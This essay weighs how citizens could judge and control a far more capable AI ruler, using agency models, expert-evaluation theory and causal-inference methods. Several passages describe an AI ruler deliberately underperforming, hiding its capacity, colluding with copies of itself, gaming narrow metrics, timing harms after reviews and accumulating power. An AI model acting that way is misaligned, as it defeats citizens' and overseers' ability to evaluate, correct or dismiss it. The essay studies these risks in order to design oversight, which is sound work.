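An academy can partly correct for this by recording students' later results and crediting them to the original professor. Governments could do something similar, for instance by having an audit office report on each reform ten years after it began. But that report would come late for voters who decide every four years, and the academy's method works largely because hundreds of professors teach the same material to interchangeable groups of students.

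Evidence from medicine is more alarming and less reliable. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents rated their health care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. Fenton and colleagues combined the answers into a single score, then looked at hospital use and spending in the following year, and at deaths over an average of 3.9 years among the 36,428 people for whom they had mortality data.

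The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 8.8% higher health spending, but were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to requests for tests and drugs of little benefit, some of which then do harm.

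Nobody assigned these patients to satisfying or unsatisfying doctors, so the study can't establish that explanation. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of health care, but seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. However, the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the difference in mortality grew to 44% when the researchers excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. Still, only 1,396 people died, and Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues acknowledge in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) that critics called the adjustment for illness inadequate.

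The size of the effect is also suspicious. In a commentary quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the excess in deaths was far larger than the excess in hospital admissions. If unnecessary treatment were killing people, the difference in treatment should be larger than the difference in deaths. The study is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients harms them, though it does give a reason not to take satisfaction as proof of good medical care.

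Four of the five survey questions were about the doctor's manner, which patients can judge well. An AI ruler could listen to every citizen, explain each decision in plain language and never run short of time. Citizens would be right to value that, and might rate the ruler very highly for it regardless of how its policies affected them.

### Judging the expert instead of the work

Laypeople who can't judge an expert's work can still look for signs that the expert is reliable. Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem as Goldman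 framed it, but agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute by assessing the issue themselves.

Goldman's novice has two experts to compare, but citizens under an AI ruler with no human peers may have only one, which weakens some of Goldman's types of evidence more than others.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises or whether they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a less reliable sign, because witnesses can be coached. Against human critics, a far more capable ruler would probably win such debates whether its policy was good or bad. Winning would show only that it knew more than they did, which is already assumed. The debate would be more informative if the ruler faced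 an AI system of similar ability, though the audience would still have to tell a sound rebuttal from one that merely looked sound.

Agreement from other experts counts only if they could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with some probability theory. Let H be the claim that a reform will raise employment, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The evidence from their agreement is the product of two ratios:

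[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

Suppose that X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is 4, so a citizen who was 50% confident in H should become 80% confident when she learns that X believes it. If Y also believes H, is just as reliable and makes up his mind independently, the second ratio is also 4, and her confidence should rise to about 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and she should stay at 80%, however many people like Y there are. In an intermediate case, where Y goes along with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the second ratio is 1.5 and her confidence should rise to about 86%.

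Goldman's example of blind agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his opinion. A thousand copies of an AI ruler would likewise add no support to the first one's opinion, and a different system trained on much the same data might add very little. Human economists could add some by examining the ruler's reasoning and looking for objections it had missed, but only for the parts they understood. If an economist endorsed the rest because she couldn't fault it, her agreement would add no more support than that of the guru's followers.

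Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, in which people who already know a subject certify that someone else has mastered its methods and basic facts. Human examiners could establish that an AI ruler knew at least as much public finance as they did, which would be useful because it would catch an incompetent system. But they couldn't certify the abilities in which it exceeded them, and those would be the main reason for putting it in charge.

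Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and an AI ruler's lack of peers weakens them less than it weakens other evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer could know this in advance, but on the day anyone there can check it. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, laypeople can conclude that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. The same applies to repairs and to other practical successes, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon. There are countless wrong ways to do that, so a crew that succeeds probably didn't guess.

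An AI ruler could build up a record like this, and citizens should want it to. Formal results on testing forecasters show that some tests can be passed without any knowledge of the subject, so the test needs careful design. Policies are also harder to judge than eclipse forecasts. Goldman says a novice can recognize a successful repair by seeing that the system recovers faster than untreated systems do. Drivers can make this comparison because they have seen plenty of cars that nobody fixed, but citizens can't see how their own country would have done without the policy.

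Most of this evidence concerns experts' competence, but evidence about their interests helps a novice judge their good faith. Goldman considers it some of the easiest evidence for a novice to obtain. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can recognise the possible bias without knowing anything about cancer.

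Citizens could ask the same questions about the company that built their ruler, such as who owns it and which policies would make it richer, but they would have more trouble detecting bias in the system itself. A corrupt minister leaves evidence, such as bank transfers and favours to relatives, that a journalist can find without understanding tax policy. An AI ruler might favour some outcome because of an accident of its training, without anyone having paid for it or stood to gain. Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would turn to for a second opinion have it too. If every system capable of checking the ruler came out of similar training, citizens could consult all of them and get the same wrong answer.

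## How much could a more capable ruler hold back and stay in office?

Even if citizens could measure exactly what their ruler delivered, and luck, charm and recent news never misled them, a ruler acting in bad faith could give them far less than it was able to. They might still be right to keep it. How much it could hold back depends on how much it would lose if dismissed, and on whether dismissing it would leave citizens worse off.

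### Setting a threshold

The economist Robert Barro published an early model of this problem in 1973, and Ferejohn built on it in 1986. In both models, voters re-elect the ruler only if its performance meets a threshold they set. The ruler weighs what it could gain by ignoring voters for one term against what it would gain by staying in office.

In an invented example, an AI ruler can produce benefits worth 100 each term. It delivers some of this to citizens and keeps the rest for its own ends. It values an amount kept next term at 90% of the same amount kept this term. If citizens dismiss it, it gets nothing and never returns, and the human government that replaces it delivers benefits worth 10 each term.

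Call the threshold *x*. A ruler that always meets it keeps 100 − *x* in every term, and the total value of this to the ruler is

(100 − *x*) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × (100 − *x*)

A ruler that ignores the threshold keeps 100 once and gets nothing afterward. It will therefore meet the threshold as long as 10 × (100 − *x*) is at least 100, so citizens can demand up to 90. If they demanded 91, the ruler would get only 90 by meeting the threshold, so it would keep the 100 and lose office.

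The 10 that the ruler keeps each term is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains at the principal's expense because the principal can't perfectly monitor or replace it. Citizens can't reduce this rent to zero, because a ruler that gained nothing from office would have no reason to fear losing it. Ferejohn therefore finds that voters have more control when office is more valuable and when politicians care more about the future. A ruler that valued the next term at half of this one would deliver at most 50, while one that valued it at 0.99 would deliver up to 99. An AI ruler doesn't age, so it might be very patient, which would be good for citizens.

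The calculation also assumes that the ruler can't take more than one term's worth of benefits before it leaves. If it could take 500, say by selling public assets, citizens could demand no more than 50. If it could take 1,000, no threshold would deter it from doing so.

A known departure date also undermines a ruler's incentive to perform. As Ferejohn explains, Barro's politicians have a final term that everyone can foresee. They have no reason to perform in that term, so voters wouldn't re-elect them for it. Knowing this, the politicians have no reason to perform in the term before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this problem by treating the competitors as parties that last indefinitely and discipline their own members. An AI ruler needn't retire, but a published plan to replace it with a newer model in eight years would bring the problem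 back.

Ferejohn also makes the voters' job harder than in the example above. His ruler sees how favourable conditions are before deciding how much effort to make, while voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions. The ruler tries only when conditions are good enough to make meeting the threshold worthwhile. Ferejohn notes that the greater the officials' informational advantage, the more rent they can earn.

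In one version of Ferejohn's model, conditions vary evenly between 0 and 1. He calculated that under the best threshold the ruler tries only when conditions are above 0.5, and so loses office half the time. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found that he had overlooked how a strict threshold in later terms makes office less attractive, which weakens the ruler's motivation now. If dismissed rulers never return, voters do better by easing the threshold over time, although this would make them look as if they were gradually losing interest. The ruler then tries when conditions are above 0.5 in the first term, 0.38 in the second and 0.34 in the third, approaching 0.32 in the long run, so its chance of re-election rises from 50% to about 68%.

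### When citizens would rather not carry out the threat

Citizens' demand for 90 works only if the ruler believes they would dismiss it for delivering 89. But a human government would deliver 10, so they would lose 79 a term by dismissing the ruler. Even a ruler that delivers 11 is better for them than a human government if they expect it to keep doing so. A ruler that understands this can hold back almost 90 for itself.

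In Ferejohn's model, voters can credibly threaten to remove a politician who performs below any threshold they choose. Gieczewski and Li point out that this is because the politicians in the model are interchangeable. An AI ruler and its human replacement would not be interchangeable.

Reputation might help citizens a little. If they forgave the ruler for delivering 50 instead of 90, the ruler might decide that they would forgive anything and deliver nothing from then on. Citizens who expected this should dismiss the ruler at the first lapse, and a ruler that knew they expected it would keep delivering 90. In theory this can work without any law. But it looks fragile, because after a lapse the ruler can offer to deliver 50 a term from then on, and both sides would prefer that to dismissal.

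A more reliable method is to take the decision away from citizens. A constitution could end the ruler's mandate automatically unless an independent office certifies that the ruler has delivered at least 90. This rule would have to be very hard to repeal, because citizens would want to repeal it as soon as the ruler fell short, and a ruler that expected them to succeed would deliver less than 90.

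Binding rules help less if citizens don't know what the ruler can do. Suppose its capacity may be 20 or 100. A ruler with a capacity of 20 will deliver at most 18, by the same calculation as before, and if citizens demand more, it keeps all 20 and leaves office. So 18 is the highest threshold that both types of ruler would meet, and the ruler with a capacity of 100 can meet it while keeping 82.

| Citizens' position | Ruler with capacity 20 | Ruler with capacity 100 |
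|---|---|---|
| Know its capacity and can bind themselves | delivers 18, keeps 2 | delivers 90, keeps 10 |
| Don't know its capacity, can bind themselves and play safe | delivers 18, keeps 2 | delivers 18, keeps 82 |
| Can't bind themselves and have only a human government to turn to | delivers just over 10, keeps just under 10 | delivers just over 10, keeps just under 90 |

Citizens could instead risk setting the threshold at 90. If they also value each term at 0.9 of the one before, a threshold of 18 is worth 180 to them in total. A threshold of 90 is worth 900 if the ruler has the higher capacity. If it has the lower one, they get nothing this term and 10 a term from a human government afterwards, which is worth 90. On average, the higher threshold is therefore better for them if they think the chance of the higher capacity is more than one in nine. But if the ruler has the lower capacity,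 they will have thrown out a ruler that would have given them nearly twice as much as its successor.

An able ruler also has a reason never to show what it can do. If it delivered 60 in an emergency, citizens would learn that it could, and they might permanently raise the threshold. Soviet factory managers likewise held back output because planners based each year's target on the previous year's production.

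### Rival rulers

Citizens' threat to replace an AI ruler is more convincing if other AI systems are ready to take over. If a rival also has a capacity of 100, and citizens can hold it to 90 as well, they lose nothing by switching, so their demand for 90 is credible without any constitutional rule.

The rivals only have to be available, like the challengers in Ferejohn's model, and they needn't match the ruler's capacity. If several rivals have a capacity of 50 and citizens can get 45 from any of them, a ruler with a capacity of 100 has to offer at least 45 to stay in office.

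Rivals also reduce how much citizens lose by finding out what is possible. Suppose citizens insist on 90 and replace each system that fails with another whose capacity may be 20 or 100. They lose one term's benefits with each failure instead of returning to human government permanently. Insisting on 90 is then better on average than settling for 18 if each new system has more than about a 2.4% chance of having a capacity of 100. This assumes that the systems' capacities are independent. If they all came from similar training, one failure would suggest that the others were more likely to fail too.

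Dismissal is a weaker threat if the ruler expects to come back. Ferejohn finds that voters have less control with two parties than with many, because a party that loses to its only competitor can expect to return when that competitor loses. In the example, if two AI systems take turns and a dismissed one expects to return after one term, the most that citizens can demand falls from 90 to about 47.

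Citizens are worse off if potential rulers collude. If every available AI system delivers 11 and expects the others to do the same, citizens gain nothing by switching between them. Ferejohn assumes that politicians don't collude, which he considers plausible when there are many of them. He suggests that in one-party states, the ruling party may make collusion possible by controlling who can enter politics.

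Rival AI systems might not need to agree with each other to hold back. A human minister who loses office usually minds that someone else now enjoys its benefits. But if an AI ruler's successor is a copy of it, or shares its goals because the same company trained both, whatever the successor holds back serves those goals just as well. The first ruler loses nothing by being dismissed, so no performance threshold for staying in office gives it a reason to deliver anything. Citizens would therefore need rivals with different goals, which probably means different developers and training methods, and some way to detect cooperation between them. They might also have to pay for several frontier systems even though only one governs. If one developer were well ahead, citizens might not be able to buy an equal rival at any price.

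### Are smarter agents worse for the people they serve?

So far, the ruler's greater capacity has done citizens little good unless they knew about it and could credibly threaten dismissal. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether more capable agents are generally worse for the people they act for. The dispute began with a scenario by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't look like a malicious system suddenly seizing power.

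In his scenario, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Over time, companies make profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Citizens gradually lose influence over where society is going, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong. Systems that seek influence for its own sake may also become entrenched, because they would do well on whatever test people set them. If many of these systems failed at once, people could lose control quickly and permanently.

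In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson rejects Christiano's prediction, as he reads it, that agency rents will grow so fast as AI improves that people end up worse off than before. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce, so that people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much to them. He says economists have studied agency problems at length and haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the rents in them are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom, and says it's far from obvious that the child would be better off choosing from a stupider pool of candidates.

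An example shows why intelligence alone needn't raise rents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a mine owner who can't see whether a miner is working hard. The miner has a two-in-three chance of finding gold if he works hard and a one-in-three chance if he doesn't. Suppose that hard work costs him the equivalent of $30 and that the owner can reward success but can't fine him for failure. The bonus for finding gold has to be at least $90, because working hard raises his chance of getting it by only a third. On average he then receives $60 for $30 worth of work, so his rent is $30. He already reasons perfectly, so a cleverer miner facing the same odds couldn't get any more, though one who secretly knew of a richer seam could.

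The AI ruler is in the position of that last miner. When citizens know its capacity and can bind themselves, Hanson's proportional rule holds exactly, since the ruler keeps 10% whether its capacity is 20 or 100. When they don't know its capacity and play safe, a fivefold rise in capacity increases what it keeps 41-fold, from 2 to 82, and citizens gain nothing from the increase. They are still no worse off than under human government, because they can always go back to it. The example therefore gives some support to Hanson's view that delegating to better agents needn't be a disaster, as long as citizens can still dismiss the ruler.

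Hanson says agency problems do get worse when agents' information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, when outcomes are noisy, when agents are more unusual and when agents can coordinate more easily. Most of these conditions would apply to an AI ruler without peers. Rauba and colleagues give reasons to expect a lot of hidden information from AI systems in particular. An overseer doesn't see everything a system has read during a task, can't easily work out from the numbers inside a model what it is computing, and often gets an explanation written afterwards instead of the reasoning that led to the decision. They argue for using economic models but don't measure how large the resulting losses are.

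In replying to Hanson, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature and consulted several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have mostly had no reason to write such models, because they study cases where the principal is at least as sophisticated as the agent, as when a company writes a contract for its customers. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson therefore think that existing models provide little evidence about AI either way, and that small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its results. They see some reasons why rents might be lower with AI, for example because developers can copy a system far more easily than they can train another human expert.

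They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems accumulated them and eventually had more influence than people. Models of agency measure how much the agent gains but not what it does with the gains. In the example, a ruler that meets a threshold of 18 for five terms has set aside 410 while citizens have received 90. If the ruler can turn those resources into political power, the assumption that citizens can dismiss it may not last.

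Hanson considers this kind of reply too easy, since anyone can dismiss any economic theory by pointing to an untested assumption. He also says he never claimed that the literature proves Christiano wrong, only that people who expect AI to be radically different from other agents have to make the case. That seems fair, and for an AI ruler, his own list already includes part of that case. He is probably right that intelligence by itself isn't the problem, but a ruler far more capable than any possible replacement would also be hard to observe and hard to do without.

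### When it helps to be ignorant or stubborn

Educating voters, an obvious remedy, can backfire if rulers adapt to what voters know. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that voters who have more information, or use it more rationally, sometimes get worse government.

In the main model, a politician is either a moderate, who always chooses the policy voters want, or an extremist, who prefers a different one. There are two terms with an election between them. If voters can see the policy, they will spot any extremist who departs even slightly from what they want. She therefore has to imitate a moderate completely to be re-elected, and if that isn't worth it to her, she may as well do as she likes. If voters see only how well off they are, they can't identify her with certainty, because luck also affects their welfare. She then moderates a little,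 because doing so slightly improves her chances of re-election.

Suppose that half of all politicians are moderates, that an extremist's favourite policy lies 1 unit from the voters' and that the first term counts for 72% of voters' welfare. By Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's equations, an extremist chooses her own favourite policy if voters are informed, and a policy about 0.73 units from the voters' favourite if they are uninformed. Informed voters select better, with a moderate in office in the second term 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for uninformed voters. But they do worse in the first term. If voters' loss is the squared distance between the policy and the one they want, their expected loss over both terms is 0.43 when informed and about 0.32 when uninformed. If the second term counted for slightly more, an extremist facing informed voters would imitate a moderate completely,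 and informed voters would do better overall than uninformed ones.

Rational voters also lose out when sanctioning and selection conflict, because they vote only to select. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that, in their model, some departure from rational voting almost always makes voters better off. Even blaming politicians for bad luck can sometimes help, because it may give an extremist a stronger reason to moderate. They argue that judging how well a democracy works requires knowing how politicians respond to voters, as well as facts about the voters themselves. They don't conclude that real voters ought to know less than they do.

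The AI ruler would similarly have to deliver 90 to citizens known to be proud and quick to anger, who would dismiss it for delivering less even if that left them worse off. Sensible citizens would get just over 10. Mistaken beliefs can also help citizens. If they wrongly thought that a human government would deliver 40, the ruler would have to deliver more than 40 to stay in office, and an accurate report on human government would then reduce what they get by nearly 30 a term.

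None of this justifies keeping citizens ignorant of an AI ruler's capacity. If they can commit to a threshold, learning that the capacity is 100 lets them safely raise the threshold from 18 to 90. If they can't, the knowledge does no harm but doesn't help them much. Holding to a threshold based on a wrong guess is also dangerous, because citizens who insist on 90 from a ruler with a capacity of 20 will lose that ruler and get 10.

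The result applies only to rulers that change their behaviour to stay in office. When Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita hold politicians' behaviour fixed, better information and more rational voting never hurt voters. The same would be true of an AI ruler that acted in good faith or didn't care about being dismissed. In their second model, about effort, voters often do better when they can't see how hard a politician works. But that model assumes that neither voters nor the politician know the politician's ability. An AI ruler would probably know its own ability much better than citizens did, so the argument from effort applies poorly to it.

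### Narrow mandates

Citizens could also give an AI system a narrower job than governing well, such as collecting a given tax at the lowest possible cost or keeping the electricity supply running. (It would then no longer be an AI ruler in the full sense.) The system would have fewer resources to divert, and citizens would have a better idea of what was possible, because engineers can often estimate the lowest cost of a well-defined job. Citizens could also replace it more easily, since a rival would need to be good at only one thing.

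A narrow mandate needs a measure of success, however, and the system will work towards whatever that measure includes. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding a measured task more strongly makes the agent work harder on it, but the agent may take that effort from the other tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be best to offer no performance reward at all, even for a task that the principal can measure perfectly.

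A made-up example shows how large the loss can be. An AI running a hospital system has 100 hours of computing time a day to divide between shortening waiting times and improving diagnoses. The benefit from each task is 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the AI divides the time evenly, patients get a benefit of about 71 from each task, or 141 in total. Suppose the health ministry has no measure of diagnosis and will replace the AI unless waiting times are as short as possible. The AI then puts all 100 hours into waiting times. The published figures show a 41% improvement, from 71 to 100, but the total benefit to patients falls by 29%, from 141 to 100.

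More computing power would reduce this conflict for a system acting in good faith, because it could do both jobs well. It wouldn't help with a system that deliberately held back. Such a system would meet the target for waiting times and divert resources from diagnosis, which nobody was checking.

Adding more measures helps if they cover what was missing. The ministry could have specialists re-examine a random sample of patients and judge the system on its diagnoses too. This works as long as the specialists can recognise a better diagnosis. Otherwise the new measure is just another target for the system to meet, and Christiano worried that AI would become extremely good at meeting targets.

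Holmström and Milgrom's work also suggests separating the jobs. A principal can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Citizens could let an AI system run refuse collection under a strict threshold and leave child protection to people, or to a different system whose survival didn't depend on its figures. They would lose some of the benefits of having one ruler coordinate everything, since housing policy affects both services. The second system would also risk little by holding back, so citizens would have to rely on its good faith.

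## Can anyone tell how another ruler would have done?

Citizens can set a sensible threshold only if they know roughly what their ruler could have delivered, but nobody observes that counterfactual outcome.

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take the invented tax reform, after which 10.2 million people had jobs. Write *Y*(reform) for employment with the reform, and *Y*(none) for employment in the same country and year without it. The effect of the reform is

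*Y*(reform) − *Y*(none)

A country either passes a reform or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes they need to compare. Even a perfect census that counted every worker could not measure the other. Researchers estimate it using a stand-in, such as the same country a few years earlier or a similar country in the same year, but each stand-in depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check.

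### Comparison with other countries and other leaders

Voters often compare their country with its neighbours, but using this comparison to judge a ruler assumes that the countries would have fared alike under equally good rulers. Growth also varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to who is in charge, which makes it harder to judge a ruler by the country's growth.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much individual national leaders since 1950 had added to economic growth. They removed shocks that hit a whole region in a given year, then compared growth under each leader with growth under the same country's other leaders. They could distinguish a leader's effect from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had served at least three years.

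Leaders do differ in their effect on economic growth. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had earlier studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. But luck moves growth by about 5 points from year to year, and most leaders aren't in office long enough for the luck to average out.

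Easterly and Pennings also simulated growth under imaginary leaders whose true contributions they knew. Estimates based on average growth in office were typically off by 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points. The best statistical method, which credits leaders with only about a sixth of what their growth record suggests, was off by 1.3. A citizen who ignored the growth figures would therefore do much better than one who took them at face value, and almost as well as an expert.

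Autocrats have more power than democratic leaders, and Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found that political leaders make more difference than chance would explain, particularly outside democracies. Easterly and Pennings agree that autocrats' contributions to growth vary more, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, so it's no easier to tell which autocrats were good for growth than which democratic leaders were.

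Researchers can learn more about a type of ruler, because they can pool many cases. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers from 1900 to 2020. They estimate that after 15 years, income per person was 10% lower than it would plausibly have been without a populist government. A VoxEU column on the same research gives a simpler comparison, in which annual growth was about one percentage point below both the country's usual rate and the world's. Over 15 years, that would compound to a loss of about 14%. But some countries may elect populists because the economy is already in trouble, and the simple comparison would then attribute that trouble to the populist. The researchers therefore used synthetic control, which builds a comparison to fit each case.

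### A California without the tobacco law

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for a large anti-smoking campaign. Annual sales averaged 116.0 packs per person from 1970 to 1988 and 60.4 packs from 1989 to 2000, according to the tutorial *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*. But Americans elsewhere were giving up smoking too, and sales in California had been falling since the late 1970s.

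Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimated what would have happened without California's tobacco law. They excluded four of the other 49 states because they had introduced their own tobacco programmes and seven because they had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, leaving 38. No single state's smoking pattern was quite like California's, so they chose a weighted average of the remaining states to match California on cigarette prices, income, the share of young people, beer consumption and cigarette sales in three earlier years.

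The best match was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut. In 1988, sales were 91.6 packs per person in this synthetic California, 90.1 in the real one and 114.2 in the average of the 38 states. Sales in the two Californias had moved closely together since 1970 but separated after the law passed. By 2000, sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower. The gap averaged almost 20 packs from 1989 to 2000, or about a third of the raw fall.

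To see whether a gap like this could be luck, Abadie and colleagues ran the same procedure on each of the 38 other states, as if it had passed the law in 1988. For each state, they divided the synthetic version's error after 1988 by its error before. California had the highest ratio of the 39. A state picked at random would have a 1 in 39 chance, or 2.6%, of being the one with the highest ratio. With so few states, the test couldn't have produced a smaller probability, however large the effect was. Fowler and Hall's coastal comparisons without any shark attacks follow the same logic.

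This is good evidence by the standards of policy research, and citizens don't have to take the government's word for it, because the sales figures are public and the researchers published their software. The estimate assumes that the mixture of states that tracked California for 19 years would have continued to track it without the law, and that the law didn't affect those other states. If tobacco companies moved their advertising from Utah to California, smoking in Utah would have fallen and the estimate of the law's effect would be too low. If Californians bought more smuggled cigarettes, the estimate would be too high.

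The method also fails for places unlike any others. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of all the states in the comparison every year before 1989, so no average of the other states could match it. Its synthetic version was off by about 59 packs in a typical year, compared with less than 2 for California's.

### How many years would it take?

Randomised trials remove the need to search for a good match. A lottery decides which regions get a policy, so the regions with and without it will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Any later difference between the two groups is due to the policy or to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

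Suppose that a country's growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 points a year, and a new ruler raises it by 1 point above a baseline that citizens somehow know exactly. They want a test that mistakes luck for an effect only 5% of the time and detects a real effect of this size 80% of the time. The number of years they need is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 31

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If they randomise a policy with the same effect over 40 regions and treat half of them, each year gives them 20 treated and 20 untreated regions to compare, and they need just over 3 years.

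| Comparison | Years needed |
|---|---|
| One country, 1-point effect, baseline known | 31 |
| The same, but with the baseline estimated from the previous ruler's record | 63 under each ruler |
| One country, 1.5-point effect and 5 points of yearly noise, as in Easterly and Pennings' simulations | 87 |
| 40 regions, half treated at random, 1-point effect | 3 |
| The same, but with regions that also differ in their long-run growth by a standard deviation of 1 point | 15 |

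The three-year figure assumes that each region's luck is independent of other regions' luck and of its own luck the year before. A national boom doesn't affect the comparison, since it lifts both groups equally. Lasting differences between regions are a problem because they don't average out over time, but researchers can correct for much of this using each region's earlier growth.

Voters can act on evidence that falls short of scientific proof. Suppose a ruler is equally likely to add 1 point to annual growth or nothing, and voters keep it if average growth is more than half a point above the baseline. After four years, they will decide correctly about 69% of the time. This is much better than chance and may be enough for a decision they can reverse four years later, but it would be a poor basis for handing over power permanently.

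Citizens could gather evidence about an AI ruler faster than about a human one, because copies of the same AI system could govern thirty countries at once. If the countries had independent shocks and known baselines, citizens could gather thirty-one years' worth of evidence in about one year. A very capable ruler might also have much larger effects. If it added 5 percentage points to yearly growth, citizens could detect the improvement in less than two years.

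Citizens still wouldn't know how much the ruler had held back. Suppose it added 5 points but could have added 6. Even if citizens had somehow learned that 6 was possible, they would need another 31 years to tell a ruler that adds 5 from one that adds 6, because the difference is again one point.

### Quiet decades

Even a large effect is hard for citizens to detect when it is on something that rarely happens. Suppose a careful ruler keeps the yearly risk of some catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%, and a careless one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the careful ruler and 90% under the careless one, so, as with the levee, citizens learn almost nothing from those years. A citizen who starts out 50% confident that her ruler is the careful one should be about 52% confident after a decade without a catastrophe, and would need about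 325 such years to reach 95%.

Over a century, however, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% under the careful ruler and 63% under the careless one. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence of carelessness, but removing the ruler afterwards would be of limited use.

The usual solution is to count near misses, as air accident investigators do. If every catastrophe comes with about a hundred lesser incidents, such as a dangerous sample going missing from a laboratory, the careless ruler will have about ten incidents in a decade and the careful one about one, so citizens would rarely confuse the two. But this works only if someone reports the incidents honestly and they have the same causes as the catastrophes. An AI ruler might handle missing samples very well and still expose the country to a danger that causes no lesser incidents beforehand.

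### What a far more capable ruler changes

All of these comparisons need a place the ruler doesn't govern. Abadie and colleagues ended their study period in 2000 because so many states were adopting anti-tobacco measures by then that few would have been left to compare. The same could happen faster with a successful AI ruler. If its first country did well, others would want it too, and once they all had it, nobody could say how they would have done without it.

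Countries could deliberately slow the AI ruler's spread. If forty of them wanted it, a lottery could decide the order in which they adopted it, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison for those that already had it. This would work until the last country joined. People near the end of the queue might resent waiting ten years for better hospitals.

Human-governed countries might also stop being a fair comparison well before then. If they copied the AI ruler's best ideas, the AI would look less useful than it was. If the AI drew away their companies and skilled workers, it would look more useful than it was, because part of the gap would come from the harm to those countries. And after twenty years of AI rule, a country could be like New Hampshire, too different from the others for any mixture of them to resemble it. Researchers might be able to estimate the effect of the first year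 of AI rule quite well but have no idea what effect a decision in the twenty-first year had.

Even a good comparison can mislead when effects come late. Suppose that an education reform lowers growth by half a point for ten years and raises it by a full point from then on. Every comparison in the first decade would count against it. A ruler acting in bad faith could instead choose policies whose benefits arrive before the review and whose harms arrive after it. Human politicians already do this, but they have only a rough idea of when the harms will arrive. Researchers sometimes use early signs in place of the final result, such as test scores in place of adult earnings. Carrell and West's professors show how that can go wrong even in a familiar setting, and under a new kind of policy the early sign might no longer predict the result.

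Human governments may also be too low a baseline for judging an AI ruler. One that could double incomes in ten years but raises them by only 40% would still do better than almost every human government in history. Countries governed by AI systems from other developers would be a better comparison. If one of them raised incomes by 80%, citizens of the first country would know that at least that much had been possible somewhere, and could ask why their own incomes rose half as much.

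### Trials that the ruler doesn't control

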